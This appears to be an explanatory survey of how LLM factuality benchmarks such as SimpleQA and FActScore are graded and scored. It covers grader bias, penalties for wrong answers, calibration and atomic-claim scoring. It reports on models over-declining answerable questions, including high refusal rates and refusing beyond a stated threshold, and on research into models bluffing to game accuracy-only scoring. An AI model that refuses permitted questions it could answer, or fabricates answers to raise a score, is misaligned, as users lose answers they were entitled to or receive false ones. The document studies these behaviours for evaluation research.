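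The correction also can't change the order of two models if the grader is equally accurate on both, because a higher observed score always gives a higher true rate. A grader whose accuracy differs between models is a more serious problem for rankings.

### Graders that override the reference answer

A grader's own knowledge of the subject may conflict with the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, created such conflicts by replacing the reference answer to each question with a wrong one. They wrote one reply that matched the original answer and another that matched the replacement. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement was either an implausible name from another question or a plausible one, the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. A grader that followed its instructions would accept whichever reply matched the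 reference answer it was given.

The researchers tested thirteen graders on four sets of questions. The table shows the accuracy of four of the graders on SciQ, a set of science questions. Since half of the replies match the reference answer, guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Grader | Implausible replacement: before → after | Plausible replacement: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
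| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

The graders mostly failed by rejecting replies that matched the false replacement for the reference answer. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement matched the grader's own answer, so the graders could do the task but gave too much weight to their own answers. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ with implausible replacements from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased that drop to 66 points, but helped somewhat with plausible replacements.

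Errors in SimpleQA's answer key probably resemble the plausible replacements, such as a date that is off by a year. Its questions are also obscure, so a grader will often have no confident answer of its own. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four sets, which suggests the problem is much smaller with newer graders. But a benchmark that still uses an older grader may be affected.

It is safer to have the grader follow the answer key, even when the key is wrong, and to correct the key separately. If the grader overrides a wrong reference answer, a model that gives the true answer gets credit, but the score then depends on the grader's own knowledge and could change if the grader is replaced.

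A model that grades strictly by the reference answers can mark correct answers wrong when those references are incomplete. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that were originally labeled incorrect but that people judged to be factually right. Graders given only the reference answers scored them about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while graders also given retrieved facts scored them between 0.65 and 0.78.

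Feng and colleagues therefore built a grader that accepts any answer matching the reference and otherwise consults evidence retrieved for the question. On new answers, it withheld 8% of the credit that correct answers deserved, compared with 20% for a simple grader that saw only the references. But it also gave wrong answers 7% of full credit, compared with 3% for the simple grader. This trade-off suits sets such as Natural Questions, where many questions have several acceptable answers, better than SimpleQA, whose annotators tried to exclude such questions. Researchers can also notice missing answers when many models keep giving the same valid synonyms, as happened with *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026).

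### Favouring related models

OpenAI used a ChatGPT model to grade SimpleQA, and Haas and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade their version of the benchmark. This would be unfair to other developers if graders favoured models from their own family.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested twelve models as graders on tasks where a program could establish the right verdict. The graders had to decide whether a text followed instructions such as avoiding commas, or whether code passed a given test. For each grader, they measured how often it passed work that had failed, then divided the rate for its own work by the rate for work from unrelated models.

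On the coding tasks, this ratio was about 20 for GPT-5. 97% of its verdicts were right, but its mistakes strongly favoured its own code. On the instruction-following tasks, the ratio was above 1 for every model except one, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. A majority vote of five graders from different families reduced the bias without removing it.

Some studies find no such bias when the criteria are clear. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant favouritism when graders had a reference answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna followed a fixed marking scheme and gave its own answers an average of 0.874, slightly less than the 0.886 it gave Claude Sonnet 5's. The bias is easier to find when graders must state a preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight medical answers to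 each question and placed those from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other graders did.

Grading a short answer is more like checking it against a marking scheme than picking the answer one prefers, so a grader's bias towards its own family of models probably has little effect on SimpleQA scores. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 1% of other models' wrong replies and 2% of those from its own family. A related model that gets 60% of the questions wrong would gain 0.6 points from the bias. This could decide a close contest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 by 3.3 points on SimpleQA Verified, even with an OpenAI model as the grader. Using graders from several companies is a cheap precaution, and *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* takes the majority verdict of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

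### Doubts and refusals

A grader can also penalise models for expressing doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took replies that people had already graded and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the answers. GPT-4o marked 92.7% of one model's correct replies as correct before the change and 73.7% after it. The small model Llama-3-8B fell from 95.0% to 47.8%, whereas GPT-4-turbo improved slightly. People's accuracy hardly changed, going from 87.3% to 87.0%.

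These graders are now old, and they could only mark an answer correct or incorrect. SimpleQA's instructions explicitly allow answers that express doubt and give an example, which should help. But if some of the bias remains, a model that expresses doubt will score lower than an equally accurate one that doesn't.

It is also difficult to decide whether a model has answered at all. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) had three models grade replies to both answerable and unanswerable questions. The graders agreed on 92.3% of the verdicts about refusals and 89.4% of those about answers, but the grader's decisions matched people's labels only 84% of the time. Graders that agree with one another more than with people probably share some mistakes, which a majority vote would not remove.

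The disagreement may come partly from how a refusal is defined. Xie and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it deliberately withholds a direct answer, which can include expressing uncertainty or adding essential caveats. SimpleQA's grader would mark a reply correct if it contained the reference answer, no matter how much doubt it expressed. The boundary matters because a refusal and a wrong answer can affect a model's score differently.

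## How to score a model that declines to answer

After a grader marks each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted, Wei and colleagues turn the counts into two percentages for each model. "Overall correct" is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. "Correct given attempted" is the share it answered correctly of the questions it attempted.

Overall correct rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know" and a lucky guess earns a point. Correct given attempted rewards declining, because a model can score 100% by answering one question correctly and declining the other 4,325.

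The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *n* unanswered questions, it simplifies to

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

A wrong answer adds two to the F-score's denominator and an unanswered question adds one, so declining lowers the score less than an error does. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of its attempts reaches the same score by attempting about a quarter of the questions, which gives it only 19% correct overall.

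### When guessing raises the F-score

Suppose a model has one question left, and its chance of guessing the answer is *q*. The counts *c*, *i* and *n* cover all the other questions. If it declines, its F-score is

2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n* + 1)

If it guesses, the denominator grows by two whether the guess is right or wrong, so its expected F-score is

2(*c* + *q*) / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n* + 2)

The second expression is larger when

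*q* > *c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n* + 1)

Guessing raises a model's F-score when the guess has a chance of being right that is more than half the F-score the model would get by declining. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4 on SimpleQA, so it would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right.

Wei and colleagues say only that guessing raises a model's expected F-score when the model is at least 50% sure, a flaw that Adam Kalai of OpenAI had pointed out to them. This is true but understates the problem. The threshold is half the model's F-score, so only a nearly perfect model would have one as high as 50%.

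The weakest models have the most to gain from guessing. Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of the questions and had an F-score of 8.2, so a guess with more than about a 4% chance of being right would be expected to raise its score. If it had guessed on every question it declined and got one in ten right, its F-score would have risen to 12.6, but its wrong answers would have risen from 20% of all questions to 87%.

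### Charging for wrong answers

The alternative that Wei and colleagues describe gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining and minus *p* for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance *q* of being right then earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when

*q* > *p* / (1 + *p*)

With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. A penalty of 3 raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. The threshold is the same for every model, unlike the F-score's. But somebody has to choose *p*, and the choice can change the ranking.

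Haas and colleagues reported their 2025 results on SimpleQA Verified in enough detail for readers to try different penalties. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the questions correctly and 43.6% incorrectly. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% correctly and 16.3% incorrectly, and declined the rest. The table shows how many points each model would earn per 100 questions under each penalty.

| Penalty *p* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | A program that always declines |
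|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.3 | 19.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.7 | 2.9 | 0 |
| 2 | −31.9 | −13.4 | 0 |
| 9 | −337.1 | −127.5 | 0 |

Gemini gives 36.1 more correct answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 4 and 27.3 more wrong ones, so their order reverses when *p* reaches 36.1 / 27.3, or about 1.3. Both models already score slightly below zero at that point, so any penalty large enough to put Claude Opus 4 ahead of Gemini also puts a program that always declines, and so scores zero, ahead of both.

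Other comparisons are more sensitive to the penalty. The small model o4-mini was right on 23.0% of the questions and wrong on 73.5%, while GPT-5 Mini was right on 17.3% and wrong on 23.1%. A penalty above about 0.11 per wrong answer reverses their order. No penalty can put GPT-5 ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because GPT-5 had fewer correct answers and slightly more wrong ones. A ranking holds at any penalty when the leader gives more correct answers without giving more wrong ones. Otherwise it depends on how much errors matter, and they matter more in a dosage table than in a pub quiz.

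In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 in the original version of Artificial Analysis's benchmark, and told models to answer only if confident. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, with 36%, had the best penalised score, 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always declined, which would score zero, would have come fourth.

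They also report a hallucination rate, defined as wrong answers as a share of all replies that weren't correct. It is useful alongside accuracy but misleading alone. In a later round of results from Artificial Analysis, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly everything it couldn't answer. In the same round, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but GPT-6 Astra beat it by one point on the penalised score.

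According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the revised question set correctly and has the highest penalised score, 67. Since the penalty for each wrong answer is 1, it must answer about 12% of the questions incorrectly. With a penalty of 9, its score would be about −29. None of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 could earn a positive score at that penalty either, though they were tested on different questions.

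### Do benchmarks teach models to guess?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue at length against scoring by plain accuracy. They trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthday of a person mentioned in a single obituary, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model at this stage will answer questions about such facts falsely at a rate at least about equal to the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

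The second part of the argument is about why later training, which is supposed to reduce these errors, doesn't remove them. Developers choose among models and training methods partly by their benchmark scores. If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for everything else, declining is never the best strategy, however small the chance of guessing right. A model that always guesses when unsure will then outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, gave no credit for "I don't know".

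"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that another hallucination benchmark wouldn't help much as long as the benchmarks developers care about most keep rewarding guesses. It proposes changing those benchmarks instead, with instructions telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because errors carry a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*). For *t* = 75% the penalty is 3, although the paper misprints it as 2.

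Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on SimpleQA. To reduce errors, they had the model answer each question twice, judge whether its two answers were consistent, and decline if they weren't. The table shows the results when the questions came without a scoring rule.

| Model | Correct, without → with check | Points per 100 questions at *p* = 1, without → with check |
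|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 |

A developer who considered only accuracy would reject the technique for all four models, but one who subtracted a point for each error would adopt it for all four. When the instructions stated the rule, the technique helped at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers replaced the consistency check in that case with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers.

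They also compared two smaller models. Without a stated rule, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, but GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of them. When told to make a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, which shows that the original accuracy scores had partly measured willingness to guess.

These figures also allow a check of the guessing threshold. GPT-5-mini made about 62 more attempts per 100 questions and gained 5.8 points of accuracy, so roughly 9% of the extra attempts were right. Its F-score without the instruction was 23.4, which implies a threshold of 11.7%. The extra attempts were right less often than that, and the F-score fell, as expected, to 22.0.

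None of this shows that benchmarks caused current models to guess, because the experiment tests which technique a developer would prefer, not what a model learned in training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but does not separate them empirically. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that rewards matter. Giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced their wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Rewards can therefore change how often a model guesses, but this result does not show that public leaderboards have that effect.

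#### Objections

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, must always produce a continuation and has no internal sign of whether that continuation is true. In their view, "I don't know" is just another learned phrase, so no reward can teach a model when to use it. They conclude that only an external system that checks claims against a store of facts and blocks those that fail can eliminate hallucinations.

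A reward can't supply a missing fact, but a model doesn't need to understand truth to decline usefully. It only has to decline more often when its answer would be wrong, and GPT-5-mini does. It was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to attempt, compared with roughly 9% of the extra ones it attempted when instructed to. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence also predicted when Gemma 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would decline. The model became more likely to decline than to answer once its confidence fell below about 39%.

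A practical objection is that models may not follow the stated rule. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as the penalty rose, and their scores on hard benchmarks fell far below zero. Their stated confidence hardly changed, so they could have used it to decide when to decline, but they did not. Without the consistency check, all four models in the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues also scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. Models can also decline too often. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when instructed to use a threshold of only 10%.

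Kalai and colleagues would probably reply that their proposal is meant to reveal this, since a benchmark with several stated penalties gives developers a reason to fix the problem. But developers may not want to fix it. In *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, Tangermann reports that Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued that the AI industry has no economic incentive to fix hallucinations.

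### Telling models to guess

Epoch AI made the opposite choice in August 2026, when it adopted an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Epoch AI also tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for a single best guess. It reports plain accuracy instead of the F-score because accuracy is easier to interpret.

This was because models differed widely in how often they declined. Given the bare question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. A low score could therefore mean that a model didn't know the answers or that it was cautious. With the instruction, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% across the models that Epoch AI retested.

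Epoch AI's instruction conflicts only partly with the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, because both tell the model how errors will count. The instruction amounts to a stated penalty of zero. It is the better choice for comparing how much models can recall, but the resulting accuracy doesn't show how often a model makes things up when nobody has asked it to guess, which users need to know. If developers made that accuracy their main target, the objection to rewarding guesses would apply in full, unless their models learned to guess only when told to.

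### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

A model can decline sensibly only if it can estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 75% of the answers to which it assigns 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues tested calibration on SimpleQA in two ways.

In the first test, each model gave its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Accuracy was then calculated within each of 15 equal ranges of confidence. More confident answers were more often right, but every model overstated its confidence. The larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were better calibrated than their smaller versions.

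The second test infers a model's confidence from repeated answers instead of asking the model to state it. The researchers asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and counted how often the most common answer appeared. If 60 of the 100 replies name Michio Sugeno, the model's confidence in that answer is 60%. Accuracy again rose with frequency, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

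Sampling every SimpleQA question 100 times would take 432,600 replies per model. Wei and colleagues also matched answers as strings, which can count one answer as several if the model words it differently. A model that has learned a false date may also give that date in all 100 replies.

SimpleQA probably makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 draft questions with 90% confidence and gets 90 right. If researchers keep only the ten it missed and the model repeats its answers, it will still state 90% confidence but get none right. SimpleQA's selection was much weaker and involved only some of the models tested, but it also lowers accuracy relative to stated confidence.

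Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, because overconfidence also appears elsewhere. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average across several question sets, and their overconfidence grew as one task became harder. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions about supplied documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the documents contained no distracting material.

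A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error. A model that is right on 40% of questions and states 40% confidence for every answer is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust.

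The Brier score avoids this by averaging the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.81, and one given with 10% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01. A model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right, and it does better still if it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used this score to evaluate 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

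## Splitting a long answer into claims that can be checked

A grader can mark a short answer right or wrong because it makes one claim, but a biography makes dozens, and usually some are true and some are false. One verdict on the whole text has to be either vague or very strict. Cheng and colleagues chose a strict verdict for FACTS Grounding, the part of their benchmark suite in which models write long answers based on a supplied document. An answer passes only if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support.

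Failing an answer for any mistake is sensible for a contract summary, but longer answers are then more likely to fail, and an answer with one mistake gets the same grade as one with thirty.

Even a single sentence can contain too many claims to grade as one unit. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Annotators could label such sentences "partly supported", but they might well disagree about what that means, and the label would cover both a sentence with one wrong date and a sentence where only a name is correct.

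### Atomic claims and FActScore

Min and colleagues instead split each text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Their measure, FActScore, is a text's factual precision, the share of its atomic claims that a chosen source of knowledge supports. For a reply *y*,

*f*(*y*) = supported claims in *y* / all claims in *y*

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it did not decline to answer. Every reply has the same weight, so a biography with ten claims affects the score as much as one with sixty.

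Suppose a model writes this biography of a botanist (both she and the source page are made up):

> Elin Dahl was a Norwegian botanist and painter. She was born in Bergen in 1902 and led an expedition to Greenland in 1931, which a brewery paid for.

| Atomic claim | What the source page has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl was Norwegian | "Norwegian botanist" | Supported |
| Dahl was a botanist | "Norwegian botanist" | Supported |
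| Dahl was a painter | Nothing | Not supported |
| Dahl was born in Bergen | "born in Bergen in 1904" | Supported |
| Dahl was born in 1902 | "born in Bergen in 1904" | Not supported |
| Dahl led an expedition to Greenland | "led the 1931 Greenland expedition" | Supported |
| The expedition took place in 1931 | "led the 1931 Greenland expedition" | Supported |
| A brewery paid for the expedition | Nothing | Not supported |

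The page supports five of the eight claims, so *f*(*y*) is 62.5%. Both sentences contain something unsupported, so a strict sentence-level score would be zero. The measure counts both the painting, which the page doesn't mention, and the birth year, which the page contradicts, as unsupported.

The definition relies on three assumptions:

- Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
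- All claims are equally important.
- The pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

To stay close to these assumptions, Min and colleagues asked for biographies of 183 people and checked them against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Each assumption still failed for some claims.

### Claims that nobody can settle

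When two annotators checked the same biography, they agreed on about nine claims in ten. Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the disagreements to claims whose support was open to debate. One such claim was that Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article calls him one, but the article credits Alexander Graham Bell with an earlier version of his best-known device, the metal detector. Another was that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, which depends on whether producing one music video is enough to make him one.

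Opinions are even harder to check. PerplexityAI's biography of Boseman copied a journalist's praise of him as if it were a fact. Five of the 30 unsupported claims that the researchers sampled from PerplexityAI's biographies were subjective.

Texts other than biographies contain many more such statements. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an explanation that compares the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. A checker that extracts every statement will look for evidence for the comparison, find none, and lower the score of a good explanation.

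The VeriScore measure uses only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as a time or a place. Advice, fiction and opinions don't count. The program that extracts the claims also reads the neighbouring sentences so it can replace "he" or "the film" with a name. In GPT-4's replies, this method found about two verifiable claims per sentence of biography but only three per hundred sentences of fiction.

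Song and colleagues asked three people to compare these lists of claims with lists from SAFE, an earlier method that extracts everything. The people preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgements. SAFE's lists included claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV".

Search results often can't settle even a verifiable claim. Annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with search results, which supported 55%, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for 42%. One inconclusive claim was that a systematic review on nicotine had appeared in a certain journal in 2019, with no indication of which review. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a claim it counts as unsupported has rarely been shown to be false.

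### Claims that count too much

When every claim has equal weight, a wrong birth year lowers a model's score as much as a false report of a criminal conviction. Equal weights also let one statement count several times. SAFE divided a sentence about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the last claim is true, the other three must be too, so a model could get four points for one fact.

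Splitting a false statement can also produce claims that are true but irrelevant. In a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia, one sentence named three television shows in which she had supposedly appeared. Of the eight claims the annotators considered, Wikipedia supported four, including her appearance in one show, but not her appearances in the other two. The remaining two claims were that those other programmes are television shows, which is true but has nothing to do with Garcia if she never appeared in them.

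Min and colleagues had annotators label such claims irrelevant. The sentence scores 50%, because the published totals are consistent only if irrelevant claims stay in the denominator but don't count as supported. It would score 67% if they were left out, and 75% if true but irrelevant claims counted as supported.

This choice had a large effect on PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Irrelevant claims made up 14.8% of its total, more than the 11.1% that were relevant but unsupported. Leaving out the irrelevant claims would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%. Much of its apparent inaccuracy therefore came from irrelevant material, which is a separate fault.

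### Gaps and conflicts in the source

A claim can be true even if the source used to check it doesn't contain it. Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and searched for them on the web beyond Wikipedia. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia didn't mention. If a tenth of all ChatGPT's unsupported claims were true, counting them as correct would raise its score by about three points. The real effect is probably smaller because Wikipedia covers well-known people more fully, but a sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate.

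Sometimes the evidence for a claim is on a different page of the same source. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't name the director, but the film's page does. A checker that reads only Flaherty's page will reject the claim.

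Using more pages reduces this problem but makes contradictions more likely. Wikipedia's article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gave the year he became ambassador to the Holy See as 2009 in the text and 2008 in a table. An annotator could mark either year as supported or contradicted, depending on which part they read. Semnani and colleagues found contradictions for about 3% of random Wikipedia facts, so contradictions should affect few claims in a biography. They are a much bigger problem for subjects on which sources disagree, such as unsettled scientific questions.

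### True claims in a false biography

FActScore also relies on an assumption that isn't on the list, that a text is true if all its claims are true. Chiang and Lee (2024) give a counterexample in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They asked Llama-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and a figure in American football. The model gave the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the football figure's year of death, 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim about one Dick Hanley or the other, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, even though it describes no real person.

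Chiang and Lee's corrected measure, D-FActScore, works in three steps:

1. Group the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. Find the one real person who best fits each group.
3. Check every claim in the group against that person's page only.

A biography of the explorer John Hemming that also included another man's school and a third man's physics degree scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. When people checked the claims, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore for the models that mixed people up.

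These figures come from a test designed to cause confusion. An average of 4.6 people shared each name, and the models had to write from retrieved passages that could be about several of them. Merged identities are probably much rarer in ordinary biographies, and ChatGPT avoided them far better than the open models did. But splitting can hide other false connections in the same way. If a text wrongly says that one true event caused another, and the splitter keeps both events but drops the "because", no one will check the false causal claim.

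Some statements consist almost entirely of such connections. Song and colleagues cite the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. Dividing this into smaller claims would lose the point.

### How the split changes the score

Even careful people divide the same text into claims differently. Min and colleagues had InstructGPT propose atomic claims and then asked annotators to revise them. The annotators split the claims further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.

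The score for the biography of Elin Dahl depends on how the annotator splits it into claims, even when the text, the source and the standard of evidence stay the same. If the annotator merges "Norwegian" with "botanist" and the birthplace with the birth year, three of six claims are supported and the score is 50%. If the annotator instead keeps the original eight claims but splits the expedition claim into "Dahl led an expedition" and "the expedition went to Greenland", six of nine are supported and the score is 67%.

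In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by applying several splitting methods to the same 6,000 biographies, written by twelve models, and having a language model check the resulting claims. Most of the methods gave another model instructions and examples of good splits. The table shows the coarsest and finest of these methods, along with FActScore's own and one that began with a grammatical parser.

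| Splitting method | Claims per biography | Average score | GPT-4's score | ChatGPT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest instructions | 20.2 | 33.0% | 54.8% | 51.4% |
| FActScore's instructions | 32.6 | 35.3% | 55.9% | 52.2% |
| Finest instructions | 43.5 | 33.0% | 51.1% | 48.2% |
| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 24.1% | 35.6% | 36.8% |

With instructions, the number of claims more than doubled from the coarsest splitting method to the finest, but the average score barely changed. Individual models' scores changed more, enough to reverse the order of two close models. InstructGPT fell from 43.2% with the coarsest method to 40.1% with the finest, while Alpaca 65B, an open model, rose from 42.8% to 44.0%. A difference of a few points between models is therefore hard to interpret, and scores from different splitting methods shouldn't appear in one ranking.

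The parser did much more damage because many of its claims were not in the original text. It turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", and a sentence about John Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 86% of its claims followed from the sentences they came from, compared with 96% or more for the methods in the other rows. Using it also put ChatGPT ahead of GPT-4. Wanner and colleagues recommend checking every claim against its original sentence and discarding any the sentence doesn't support, so that the model being tested isn't marked down for the splitter's mistakes.

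More recently, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) proposed splitting fewer sentences. Their paper, *ElementCheck*, argues that splitting every sentence produces needless fragments and claims that no longer match the original meaning. Their program maps the connections a sentence makes between people, places and other things. It checks the sentence whole if these connections form a compact network, and checks them separately only if the network is spread out or has unconnected parts.

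This keeps the context and saves work on easy sentences. But each sentence still gets a single final verdict, and one refuted connection is enough to refute the whole sentence. That is fine for finding sentences that need correcting, but not for measuring how much of a text is wrong, because a sentence with one error counts the same as one that is entirely false. Atomic claims were supposed to solve this problem.

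### Why precision rewards saying little

A model that writes only "Elin Dahl was a Norwegian botanist" has a factual precision of 100%, compared with 62.5% for the longer biography. A model can also raise its FActScore by declining to write about people it has little information about. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT 0.5%. If declined prompts counted as zero, ChatGPT's lead would shrink from about 16 points to 8.

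*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a measure for long answers that counts a reply as correct only if all its claims are true. It also counts a refusal that makes no claims as correct, so a model that always refuses this way gets a perfect score.

Min and colleagues recommend reporting precision together with the share of declined prompts and the average number of claims. By their automated estimate, the small models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 46. A Vicuna biography would therefore contain about 18 supported claims and 27 unsupported ones, compared with 7 and 10 for Alpaca. Which is better depends on whether the reader will check the claims.

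VeriScore combines precision and quantity in one number. If a reply has *S* supported claims out of *C*, then

precision = *S* / *C*

recall = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*

and the score is their harmonic mean. *K* is the median number of claims in all the tested models' replies to that kind of prompt. With *K* = 8, the long biography of Dahl scores 62.5%. The short one has a precision of 100% but a recall of only 25%, so it scores 40%.

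Because *K* depends on which other models are in the test, adding a few wordy ones can lower the others' scores. This kind of recall also measures only the number of supported claims. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Adding ten more facts about her childhood would improve its recall score but wouldn't fill that gap.

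### Rare subjects, late claims and long answers

ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in a large body of training text to 16% for those mentioned least. PerplexityAI also did much worse on rarely mentioned people, although it could look them up. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, found fewer hallucinations about Python code than about code in the other languages it tested, and tentatively takes this as further evidence that models make more mistakes on niche subjects.

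All three models that Min and colleagues tested also made more errors later in the biographies they wrote. Min and colleagues suggest that this happens because biographies usually begin with facts that appear in many texts, such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake may lead to later ones. If early mistakes do cause later ones, correcting the opening should improve the rest.

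To test how length affects precision, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the same 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words, changing nothing else. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, a 500-word biography has almost nine times as many unsupported claims as a 100-word one, even though the decline in precision looks small. If the first 100 words of the longer biography are as accurate as the short one, the other 400 have a precision of about 89.5%.

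The researchers tested whether mistakes spread by falsifying the opening sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and having GPT-4o continue from there. Of the later claims, 90.8% were supported after a true opening and 91.2% after a false one. In the unaltered biographies, an unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, but had no effect beyond that.

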